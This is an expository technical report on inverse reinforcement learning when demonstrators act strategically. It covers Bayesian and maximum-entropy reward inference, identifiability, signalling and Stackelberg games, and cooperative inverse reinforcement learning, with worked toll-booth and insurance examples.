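# Strategic Demonstrators in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: From Statistical Inference to Game Theory

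## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, a rule that scores each step of a task. IRL instead infers the reward function from a record of behaviour. This helps with tasks, such as driving, that people perform easily but can hardly put into a formula. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), Stuart Russell introduced the problem under its present name in 1998, but control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s as inverse optimal control. Labour economists also face it when they infer workers' preferences from their choices between job offers. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and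 IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that the standard models in IRL and economics coincide.

Every IRL problem has a demonstrator, who knows the reward and acts, and a learner, which watches, infers the reward, and later acts on what it inferred. In most IRL work, the demonstrator simply does the task, well or badly. But some demonstrators know about the learner and act partly to influence it. For example, a driving instructor exaggerates a glance in the mirror, and a motorist whose insurer records their driving brakes more gently than usual. Analysing these strategic demonstrators requires game theory. This report covers methods for non-strategic demonstrators first, because the game-theoretic methods reuse most of their components.

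### The decision problem and its inverse

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the demonstrator is in a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected total of discounted rewards from following it. Most of what follows uses Q(s, a), the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on.

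Reward functions can have any shape, but a common simplification makes them linear in features:

r(s, a; θ) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … = θ·φ(s, a)

The features φ are things the learner can measure, such as minutes of travel or exposure to traffic noise. The weights θ, called the reward parameter, represent how much the demonstrator cares about each feature. The learner knows φ and tries to infer θ.

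*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the inverse problem its standard form, which is to determine the reward function that an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition that the reward must meet when the behaviour is perfectly optimal and the reward depends only on the state. In every state, the demonstrator's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Many rewards satisfy all of these inequalities, including the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives, which turns the search into a linear programme. This works as a heuristic, but it gives the learner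 a single answer and no measure of how reliable it is.

### The Bayesian form

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) replaced the single answer with a probability distribution. The learner starts with a prior P(θ) over possible reward parameters and updates it on the demonstration D by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ)

The second factor, the likelihood, is the probability that a demonstrator with reward parameter θ would have behaved as the learner observed. It is the product of the probabilities of the actions chosen at each step. Strictly, it should also include the probabilities of the transitions between states, but Bajgar and colleagues point out that these do not depend on θ and so cancel.

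What remains is to say how θ produces actions. If the demonstrator never erred, one bad move would rule out the true reward for good. So most methods use the Boltzmann, or noisy-choice, likelihood:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; θ))

The sum runs over all the available actions b. Better actions are more probable, but no action has probability zero. The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action takes all the probability. (Some papers divide by a temperature λ = 1/β, so a large value there means more noise.)

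Suppose a cyclist rides to work by either the main road or a back lane. The learner assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to each of two reward parameters, "hurry" and "quiet". For a cyclist in a hurry, the reward is 2 for the main road and 1 for the lane. For one who wants quiet, the rewards are 0 and 2. With β = 1, the hurried cyclist takes the main road with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.731, and the quiet one with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e²) = 0.119. One morning the cyclist takes the main road.

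| Reward parameter | Prior | Probability of main road | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurry | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.366 | 0.860 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.140 |

A second ride on the main road would raise the probability of "hurry" to 0.974. Had the cyclist taken the lane on the first morning, it would have dropped to 0.234. The result depends heavily on β. With β = 3, the single ride on the main road gives 0.997, and with β = 0 it leaves the probability unchanged. The result also depends on the prior. A learner that began at 0.2 for "hurry" would end at 0.605 after the single ride.

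Suppose the learner now chooses tomorrow's road for the cyclist. If it can observe nothing more, its best choice is the road with the highest average reward under its posterior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this rule for the later phase, when the learner acts unsupervised. The main road averages 0.860 × 2 + 0.140 × 0 = 1.72 and the lane 0.860 × 1 + 0.140 × 2 = 1.14, so the learner picks the main road. If the cyclist in fact wanted quiet, that choice yields 2 units less reward than the lane would have, a loss called the learner's regret.

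With two candidates, the calculation can be done by hand. Large tasks require much more computation, because each new candidate θ requires solving a whole MDP to get its Q-values, so Bayesian methods were limited to small problems for years. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by inferring Q-values first and computing the reward from them. They report the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, on two Atari games among other tasks.

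### Feature matching and maximum entropy

Feature matching is a way to find good behaviour without identifying θ. It assumes the reward is linear and totals each feature, such as minutes or noise, along the demonstrated trips. The demonstrator's expected reward is θ times the expected totals, so any policy with the same expected totals earns the same expected reward, whatever θ is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this fact in an algorithm that takes a small number of iterations to find a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though it may never find that reward.

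Many policies can match the same totals. Maximum-entropy IRL, due to Ziebart and colleagues (2008), chooses the most random of them, which adds no preference beyond what is needed to match the data. When each action has only one possible outcome, a whole trajectory has probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), with φ now summed along the trajectory. Fitting θ by maximum likelihood is then equivalent to matching features. Each step compares the demonstrated totals with those predicted by the current θ and shifts θ by the difference, until the totals match. When outcomes are uncertain, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn against using plain entropy, because it includes the randomness of the world as well as the demonstrator's and so favours risky actions. Causal entropy avoids this by counting only the randomness in the choice of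 action. For a one-step choice like the cyclist's, the method gives exactly the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Over longer tasks the two differ slightly, because the maximum-entropy demonstrator expects to keep choosing noisily, while the Boltzmann demonstrator plans as if every later choice will be perfect.

### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

The hurried cyclist's roads were worth 2 and 1. If they were worth 7 and 6, the choice probabilities would be the same, because for a given β they depend only on the difference between the two values. They would also be the same if the roads were worth 4 and 2 and β were halved. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats both changes as trivial. The first adds the same background reward to both roads and the second changes the units, so a learner doesn't need to resolve either.

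Tasks with several steps allow a less innocent change, potential shaping. Pick any function Υ of the state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

r + γΥ(s′) − Υ(s)

If the reward is changed so that the demonstrator receives a bonus on entering each state and gives it back on leaving, the optimal policy stays the same. Along any path the bonuses cancel except for the one attached to the starting state, which no action can affect. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that for any noisy policy the learner observes and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both. So even if the learner knows the policy perfectly, the reward still has one free parameter per state. More data does not help a Bayesian learner choose between two rewards that always produce the same behaviour, because they have the same likelihood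 and the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the leftover ambiguity is harmless if the demonstrator really follows the Boltzmann or the maximum-entropy rule and the learner stays in the same environment. Every reward that fits the behaviour then ranks all policies in the same order, so the learner can use any of them. In a different environment, these rewards may rank policies differently. Suppose the hurried cyclist's 2 on the main road could be a flat 2, or could be 4 when the traffic light is green and 0 when it is red, and the light is green half the time. The two rewards have the same average and yield the same behaviour. In a town where the light is green one time in ten, the second reward makes the main road worth 0.4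 on average, so the lane, at 1, becomes the better choice. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the transition probabilities is enough for the rewards that fit to include pairs as far apart as their distance measure allows. This is a worst-case result, and the demonstrations alone will not exclude the worst pairs, though a sensible prior may.

Missing data is a second source of ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identification results to continuous states and actions, and finds that the reward is determined only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the demonstrator never reaches. The remedy is more varied demonstrations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that one task can never determine the reward, but that two rewards that agree on the best behaviour in every possible task can differ only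 by a constant. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations for the same reward under just two discount factors, or in just two sufficiently different environments, can be enough.

### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

People ride down the wrong road for all sorts of reasons, and the statistical literature has three main ways to allow for it.

The simplest explanation for suboptimal choices is random error, which the β in the Boltzmann rule already covers. Gleave and Toyer describe the maximum-entropy model this way, treating suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists prefer to assume that the cyclist always picks the better road, but that on some days a private shock that nobody else sees, perhaps a soft tyre, changes what the roads are worth. Kang proves that, with the right shape and scale for the shocks, both explanations imply the same probability for any given trajectory,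 so we can't distinguish a mistake from a hidden reason however many trajectories we observe.

Systematic bias is harder to handle because it does not average out. Researchers have mostly dealt with it by modelling the person more accurately. Evans and colleagues (2016) modelled demonstrators who discount the future hyperbolically, as people seem to, and Singh and colleagues (2018) modelled demonstrators who are sensitive to risk. The change is easy to make within the Bayesian scheme, since each model of the demonstrator supplies a different likelihood, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Choosing the right model is harder. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or workings of the environment can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

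Inferring the bias along with the reward is difficult because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a quiet-loving cyclist wrongly believes that the main road is 3 units better than it is. The main road then seems worth 3 and the other road 2, a difference of 1, so the cyclist takes the main road with probability 0.731. This is exactly the probability for the cyclist in a hurry, and no number of rides can distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved general results of this kind. They showed that when a learner infers reward and bias together from one stream of behaviour, with a preference for simple explanations, there are always degenerate solutions that something from outside the data has to rule out.

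One outside source is a second demonstrator, which the third approach uses by letting skill differ from person to person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, AAAI 2025) presents IRLEED, a current example of this approach. Each demonstrator i has their own bias εᵢ, which shifts the reward they perceive from θ to θ + εᵢ, and their own precision βᵢ, which measures how consistently they act on that reward. The algorithm fits these together with the shared θ. It adjusts each εᵢ to match that person's feature totals and adjusts θ to match everyone's totals, weighted by precision, so erratic demonstrators affect θ less. Setting every εᵢ to zero and every βᵢ to 1 gives ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that this ordinary method, applied to pooled data, yields a policy only as good as the average demonstrator.

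In a gridworld with simulated demonstrators covering 121 mixes of bias and noise, IRLEED's policies outperformed those of maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average. Tests on two Atari games combined data from a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ, the IRL algorithm it extends, and 41% higher than ILEED, an earlier method that also estimates expertise but does not account for how the environment works. Two games with five training runs each are weak evidence for such precise percentages. As expected, the gain disappears when the demonstrations are clean.

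These scores measure how well the policy performs, but for the question of what people want, it matters more whether the method finds the true reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani did not check this outside the gridworld, and they offer no guarantee of it. They cannot guarantee it because only the sum θ + εᵢ enters the likelihood. If all the demonstrators lean the same way, nobody can tell from the data whether the lean is an error or part of what they want. The method penalises large εᵢ, which pushes a shared error into θ.

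In all three approaches, the probability of a demonstration depends on θ and on facts about the demonstrator, such as β, a discount rate or εᵢ, but not on the learner. Each ride has the same probability whether the learner matches features, computes a posterior or is absent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this to an assumption that they call demonstration by expert, and they count the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models as noisy variants of it. The demonstrator is literal, meaning someone who maximises reward while demonstrating and ignores what the learner will infer. This description fits a cyclist who has no idea that anyone is keeping records, but it fits poorly when the demonstrator's choices depend on the learner's rule.

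### The vocabulary of games

A game is a situation in which what each player gets depends on what the others do. Suppose the cyclist, one player, now knows that the learner, the other, will watch today's ride and choose tomorrow's road. Game theory calls the cyclist's reward parameter θ, which is either "hurry" or "quiet", the cyclist's private type. The learner does not see the type, but both players know that each type has probability 0.5, and each knows that the other knows this. These shared probabilities are called a common prior.

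A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every situation in which the player might have to act. The cyclist's strategy specifies a road for each type the cyclist might be, and the learner's strategy specifies a road for tomorrow for each ride it might see today. Each player has four possible strategies. A payoff is what a player earns when all players carry out their strategies. In this game both players receive the same payoff, which is the cyclist's total reward over the two days, though in other games payoffs can differ or be directly opposed.

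A player's best response is a strategy that earns it the most, given the other players' strategies. The learner finds its best response with the tools already described. It takes the cyclist's strategy as the likelihood, computes the posterior, and chooses the road with the higher average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive ordinary IRL as the learner's best response to a demonstrator whose policy is fixed in advance.

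A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the hurried cyclist takes the main road, the quiet one takes the lane, and the learner copies what it saw. Each type earns 2 + 2 = 4. This is an equilibrium, because a hurried cyclist who switched to the lane would get 1 + 1 = 2, a quiet one who switched to the main road would get nothing, and the learner cannot do better than copy. In a second equilibrium, each type takes the road it likes less, and the learner always chooses the opposite of what it saw. The hurried cyclist earns 1 + 2 = 3 and the quiet one earns 0 + 2 = 2, and each would earn the same after switching today's road. Again no player can gain by changing strategy alone, although both types would be better off in the first equilibrium.

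## Why intent makes it a game, and how to write the game down

In both of those equilibria, the cyclist and the learner wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that the learner is a city with a toll booth. The city records one ride and then, for the cyclist's next four rides, puts the booth on either the main road or the lane. The cyclist pays the city 0.8 units each time they pass the booth. As before, the main road and the lane are worth 2 and 1 to a cyclist in a hurry, and 0 and 2 to one who wants quiet, so the toll is too small to make either type change roads. The city therefore wants the booth on the road the cyclist prefers, and the cyclist wants it on the other one.

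A cyclist who ignores the recording takes the preferred road. The city puts the booth there and collects 3.2 over the four rides. But a cyclist who knows this rule can take the other road once. The hurried cyclist loses 1 by doing this and the quiet one loses 2, but each avoids paying 3.2. So both types take the other road, and the city collects nothing because it still assumes the ride shows their preference. If the city responds by putting the booth on the road it did not see the cyclist take, both types do best by taking their preferred road again, which brings the reasoning back to its start.

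### The likelihood depends on the learner's rule

The learner's rule for acting on what it sees is a best response to the likelihood, the mapping from θ to behaviour. If the demonstrator gains or loses from what the learner does later, the demonstrator's best behaviour depends on the rule, so the mapping is also a best response to the rule. Because changing the rule changes the likelihood, the learner has to solve for both together instead of settling the likelihood first and then designing the rule.

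A demonstrator can have reason to act strategically even when its interests align with the learner's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games where both sides share a reward, literal behaviour is not the demonstrator's best response to a learner that runs ordinary IRL. The demonstrator does better by giving up a little reward to make its demonstration clearer.

Game theorists call the toll problem a signalling game: one player has a private type and acts, and another sees the action and responds. The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* defines it as a set of strategies and beliefs that meets two requirements. Each player acts optimally at every point, given their beliefs and the others' strategies, and the beliefs agree with Bayes' rule whenever possible. Write σ(d | θ) for the probability that type θ gives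 demonstration d, ρ(d) for the learner's action after seeing d, and μ(θ | d) for its belief. In a signalling game the definition comes to this:

- For each θ, every demonstration that σ uses earns that type the highest total payoff available, given ρ.
- For each d, ρ(d) is the learner's best action, given μ.
- For each d that some type uses, μ(θ | d) = P(θ)σ(d | θ) / Σ_θ′ P(θ′)σ(d | θ′).

Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, points out that each condition involves two of the three unknowns: the demonstrator's condition relates σ to ρ, the learner's relates ρ to μ, and Bayes' rule relates μ to σ. Ordinary IRL avoids this circularity by fixing σ in advance. For games with more stages, Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, requires the strategies to form an equilibrium of the rest of the game from every point onward.

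Spiro (2012) describes how to find these equilibria by hand. The method is to guess a strategy for the demonstrator, work out which beliefs it allows, find the learner's best actions under those beliefs, and then check that no type of demonstrator would prefer to do something else. In the toll game, the guesses "everyone takes the preferred road" and "everyone takes the wrong road" both fail this check, while the guess that both types take the lane passes.

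The city then learns nothing from a ride on the lane. Its belief stays at 0.5 for each type, so it may as well toss a coin to place the booth. Nobody takes the main road, so Bayes' rule gives no belief for that case and the analyst has to supply one. Suppose the city would conclude that anyone on the main road is in a hurry, and would put the booth there. Over the five rides, the hurried cyclist then expects 7.4 from starting on the lane and 6.8 from starting on the main road. The quiet one expects 8.4 and 8, respectively. Neither gains by switching, and the city collects 1.6 on average. This is a pooling equilibrium, meaning that all types behave alike. In a separating equilibrium, each type behaves differently, and in a semi-separating one, the types' behaviour overlaps with some probability. With these numbers, both types take the lane in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so the recording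 doesn't help the city.

### What changes for the learner

Random errors average out as data accumulate, but deliberate ones need not. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers a price to the same buyer in every round and learns from whether the buyer accepts. Suppose the goods are always worth v to the buyer. If the buyer accepts every price up to v, any sound learning algorithm ends up charging about v. If the buyer refuses everything above a few pennies, the same algorithm ends up charging pennies, and a faster learner gets there sooner. The paper measures the seller's loss by comparing the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer.

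Amin and colleagues find that the damage depends on the buyer's patience. If each round counts for 0.9 as much to the buyer as the one before, all future rounds together count for no more than ten present ones, and the seller's average loss per round can shrink to zero. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, for any algorithm there are buyers against whom the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. More data can still help, but for a different reason than in statistics. One of the algorithms alternates between testing prices and using the results, and they note that longer testing makes a lying buyer sacrifice more.

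Past behaviour is also a poor guide to behaviour under a new rule. If the city fitted its likelihood to rides from before the booth existed, it would find that hurried cyclists take the main road, but that pattern would disappear once the city used it to place the booth. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of loan applicants who sign up for many credit cards because they know the bank looks at credit scores. This breaks the statistical pattern that justified using the score.

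Transfer can fail even when nobody is misleading anyone. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a ranger who infers a poacher's preferences from his responses to a patrol. The poacher's choices depend only on how his options compare on average against that patrol. As with the cyclist's traffic light, different preferences can therefore fit those choices equally well but lead to different choices when the patrol changes. They prove that in some games, no algorithm that learns from a single fixed patrol can reliably push the ranger's loss below a certain constant, even with infinitely many observations. If the ranger varies the patrol to learn more, the loss can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Their poacher always responds to the current patrol according to his true preferences, with some noise,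 and the problem would be harder if he also cared what the ranger was learning.

A game can also have several equilibria, each with its own likelihood function. With the helpful learner, a ride on the main road meant "hurry" in one equilibrium and "quiet" in the other. The learner's inference follows Bayes' rule in both, but a learner that assumes the wrong equilibrium misjudges every cyclist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how to compute the best pair of strategies for a cooperative game, but leave open how two independent players would agree on one pair when several are equally good.

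### Who commits first

The city did badly partly because it could not commit to a rule in advance. Suppose it announces, before the ride, that it will put the booth on the road it sees the cyclist take with probability 0.65, and on the other road with probability 0.35. Taking the wrong road now saves the hurried cyclist only 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96 on average, less than the 1 the cyclist loses by taking it. Both types therefore ride honestly, and the city collects 0.65 × 3.2 = 2.08, compared with 1.6 without the announcement. The rule works only if the cyclist believes it, because after an honest ride the city knows where the booth should go and has an incentive to put it there for certain.

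This is a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will respond optimally, and that response. In the standard version, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, a follower with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the leader. Leaders generally get higher payoffs this way than in a Nash equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously, according to *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020). The leader is the player who commits first, even if the other player acts first. The cyclist rides before the city places the booth, but the city leads if it can commit to a strategy before the ride.

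But the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to find its best commitment. If it knows only how likely each type of follower is, it can choose the commitment with the best average result, which gives a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. If it tries to learn the payoffs from the follower's responses, the follower again has a reason to mislead it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes the basic form of this deception, in which a follower of one type consistently behaves like another, and the leader plays the commitment it had planned for that other type.

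Birmpas and colleagues show how much a follower can gain by faking its payoffs, using a game in which the leader picks a row and the follower a column. The leader earns 1 if both pick their first option and nothing otherwise. The second column gives the follower 0.1 whatever the leader does. The first column gives the follower 1 if the leader picks the second row and nothing if the leader picks the first. A leader who knows this picks the first row 90% of the time, which is just low enough for the follower to pick the first column, so the leader earns 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower instead behaves as if the second column gave it 1, the leader sees no way to earn anything. If the leader then settles on the second row, the follower earns 1 and the leader nothing. The leader is indifferent between the rows in this example, but Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can always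 choose fake payoffs that remove such ties, with an arbitrarily small loss to itself. Asking the follower more questions doesn't help, since it answers all of them consistently with the fake payoffs.

When neither side announces its strategy, who leads and who follows depends on how fast each adapts. Zrnic and colleagues show that if one side updates much more often than the other, the slower side leads, because it can count on the faster one to react. They cite ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage, and come back once fares have gone up. The drivers lead because the platform reacts within minutes. The follower can benefit too. In some natural cases where people try to raise their score from a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, both sides do better if the people lead. So retraining a learner after every demonstration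 affects which role it plays, whether or not its designers intended that.

### The objection that this is still Bayesian inference

A statistician could reply that the learner only needs a likelihood that allows for lying, and can then apply Bayes' rule as usual. Kadane and Larkey made the general form of this argument in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). They argued that a player should form probabilities about what the others will do and maximise expected utility, and that the search for solution concepts such as equilibrium obscures the difference between how people should play and how they do.

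Within a given equilibrium, this is correct. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) study an attacker who hides an aim from the defender of a computer network. The defender updates its belief about that aim by Bayes' rule, using the attacker's strategy as the likelihood. But they point out that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy cannot compute the posterior. In the toll game, a ride on the lane means "quiet" if cyclists are honest, "hurry" if they all take the wrong road, and nothing if they pool. Bayes' rule can be applied with any of these three likelihoods, but it doesn't determine which one is correct.

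Kadane and Larkey accepted this. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), they held that no norm of Bayesian rationality specifies how players should arrive at probabilities for one another's choices, and that whether the other players are rational is an empirical question. John Harsanyi replied in the same journal issue, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that dropping solution concepts discards the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In the toll game, that information eliminates two of the three likelihoods.

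Harsanyi's argument is stronger when the learner is about to introduce a new rule, because there is no data yet on how people behave under it. Kadane and Larkey's argument is reasonable when the rule has been in place for years and records exist from people whose true preferences later came out. The city could then estimate how people respond without assuming that they reason their way to an equilibrium, which many of them won't. It would have to repeat the estimate whenever it changed the rule.

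### Players who compete but ignore the observer

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning also combines game theory with reward inference, and it's easy to confuse with this line of research. It infers the rewards of several players from how they play against or alongside each other. For one-shot games, it is usually called inverse game theory or the inverse equilibrium problem. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the players are typically assumed to be rational and in equilibrium. The observer looks for rewards that would make the observed play an equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, relax the assumption for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, by allowing players who fall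 short of equilibrium.

These players may be very strategic towards each other, but the observer is not one of them. Their game determines the likelihood, which stays the same whatever the observer does with the data, so the observer can work it out before choosing a rule. The observer faces other difficulties. Fu and colleagues note that infinitely many games fit a single equilibrium, and they find that naively learned rewards tend to produce undesirable behaviour when the players change.

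Auctions show the difference between multi-agent IRL and IRL with strategic demonstrators. Inferring bidders' valuations from last year's bids to write an economics paper is a multi-agent IRL problem. But if the auction house uses the same estimates to set next year's minimum prices for the same bidders, and they know it, each bidder has a reason to bid low now. That makes them strategic demonstrators, even though the data may look the same. A useful test is whether anyone would bid differently if no one recorded the bids.

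Some recent work lies in between. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the learner interacts with the person it's learning from, as when a car meets a pedestrian at a junction. The pedestrian reacts to the car, but in the model each side's behaviour depends only on the current state of the world, so the pedestrian never acts to change what the car believes.

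### Writing the game down

An analyst who suspects that a demonstrator is strategic has to settle seven things before solving the game. For example, a motorist's insurer might record their braking for three months and then set the premium for the next nine.

The first step in writing down the game is to specify what each player knows. This includes the possible values of θ, the prior over them, and whether the demonstrator knows that a learner exists and how it will use the data. The motorist knows how much they enjoy driving fast, but the insurer doesn't. If the motorist doesn't know that the device is recording, they are a literal demonstrator and ordinary IRL applies.

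The game is much simpler when only one side has private information. If both have some, the motorist's best move depends on what the insurer believes, which depends on what the insurer thinks the motorist believes, and so on without end. Zhang and colleagues explain why this regress stops when the information is one-sided. The demonstrator has seen everything the learner has seen, and both started from the same prior. So the demonstrator can calculate the learner's belief for any given strategy, and the learner knows this. A single probability distribution over θ then replaces the endless beliefs about beliefs. This simplification fails if the insurer secretly consults the motorist's credit record, or if the two sides start from different priors.

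The description of the game should also include who sees which actions, and when. The insurer sees the braking but perhaps not the child who ran into the road. In the network game of Zhang and colleagues, both sides see each other's past moves and the state of the network, but neither side sees rewards during play. If the defender could see its own losses, it could infer the attacker's aim from them directly.

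The next things to specify are the phases and the horizon. Insurance has a demonstration phase, in which the learner watches, and a separate deployment phase, in which it acts. A network defender has to learn and act at the same time, so every move both reveals information and has immediate consequences. This setting calls for a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with more than one player. The description should also include how many rounds each phase has and how much each side discounts the future, since the pricing results depend on the buyer's patience.

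The game also depends on how far the players' payoffs agree. Mao and colleagues sort earlier interactive work into games where the learner shares the demonstrator's reward and games where its reward is the exact negative, and their own work covers arbitrary combinations of rewards. The insurer and the motorist fall into this last group, because both want to avoid crashes but they disagree about the premium. Treating such a case as pure cooperation or pure conflict makes it easier to solve but can reverse the answer. For example, a cooperative analysis predicts that the motorist will drive in whatever way best teaches the insurer their habits.

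The demonstration weight α measures how much the demonstrator has at stake in each phase. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, write the demonstrator's total payoff as

U = α × (value of the demonstration) + (1 − α) × (value of deployment)

Both values use the demonstrator's true reward. At α = 1 only the demonstration counts, so the demonstrator is literal. At α = 0 the demonstrator will do whatever produces the best deployment, because the demonstration has no weight. More demonstrations raise α, and more use of the learner afterwards lowers it. If the motorist cares equally about every month, α is 3/12 = 0.25. The toll game had one recorded ride and four later ones, so α was 0.2. In that game, a hurried cyclist who takes the wrong road loses α × 1 on the recorded ride and gains (1 − α) × 0.8 on the later ones, so literal riding is an equilibrium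 only if α is at least 4/9. If the booth stayed for only one later ride, α would be 0.5 and literal riding would be an equilibrium.

Some papers scale the payoff differently. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (2020) gives the demonstration a weight of w and deployment a weight of 1, which is equivalent to setting α = w/(1 + w). It describes the reward lost in a false demonstration as a natural penalty for lying. α is often the hardest entry to fill in because it depends on what the demonstrator expects the learner to be used for, so it's worth solving the game for a range of values to find where behaviour changes.

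The next step is to determine who can commit. An insurer leads if it publishes its tariff and is legally bound by it, but not if it keeps its formula secret and revises it every week, regardless of what it promises customers. The demonstrator can sometimes lead too, as with the ride-hailing drivers.

Finally, the number of demonstrators matters when the learner pools their data. A thousand motorists who each get their own premium are playing a thousand separate games. But if the insurer pools their data into one tariff for the whole town, each motorist's payoff depends on how the others drive. Fickinger and colleagues point out that this creates a game among the demonstrators even if they never meet.

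The answers determine which kinds of game in the table apply. When more than one applies, as with several motorists and a published tariff, the analysis has to combine them.

| Situation | Game class | Solution concept | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator unaware of the learner, or α = 1 | Decision problem for one person | Learner's best response to literal behaviour | Ordinary IRL |
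| Shared payoffs, one demonstrator | Cooperative game with one-sided private information | Best joint pair of strategies | Convert to a one-player problem with a hidden state, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do |
| Opposed payoffs, learning while acting | Zero-sum Markov game with one-sided private information | Equilibrium in which each side secures its best guaranteed result | Split into a sequence of one-stage games, as Zhang and colleagues do |
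| Partly conflicting payoffs, separate phases, no commitment | Signalling game | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Guess a strategy, derive beliefs and responses, check every type |
| Arbitrary payoffs, learning while acting, demonstrator reacts to the learner's actions but not its beliefs | Markov game with two different rewards | Joint policy for the two rewards | Fit the demonstrator's reward and the learner's policy in alternation, as Mao and colleagues do |
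| Learner commits first and knows how likely each type is | Bayesian Stackelberg game | Stackelberg equilibrium | Search over rules, with each type responding optimally |
| Several demonstrators, one shared outcome | Game among the demonstrators through the learner's rule | Nash equilibrium, or a strategy that is best whatever the others do | Design the rule with their incentives in mind |

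## Solving the game when the demonstrator wants to teach

When both players earn the same reward, the demonstrator has a reason to reveal θ, unlike the cyclist at the toll booth, who had a reason to hide it. The only remaining trade-off is between doing the task well now and teaching the learner so that it performs better later.

### The cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A CIRL game is a Markov game with these components:

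- a set S of world states, which both players see
- a set of actions for each player, written a_H for the demonstrator (the human) and a_R for the learner (the robot)
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive
- a common prior P₀ over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ

The starting state and θ are sampled from P₀, and only the demonstrator sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's action. Their policies can depend on the whole history of states and actions, but the learner's policy cannot depend on the rewards. An optimal pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, averaged over the possible values of θ.

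The demonstrator teaches and the learner learns because both receive more reward when the learner knows more about θ, even though this definition doesn't explicitly require either behavior. The learner helps satisfy the demonstrator's preferences without adopting them as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should help that person get coffee without wanting any itself.

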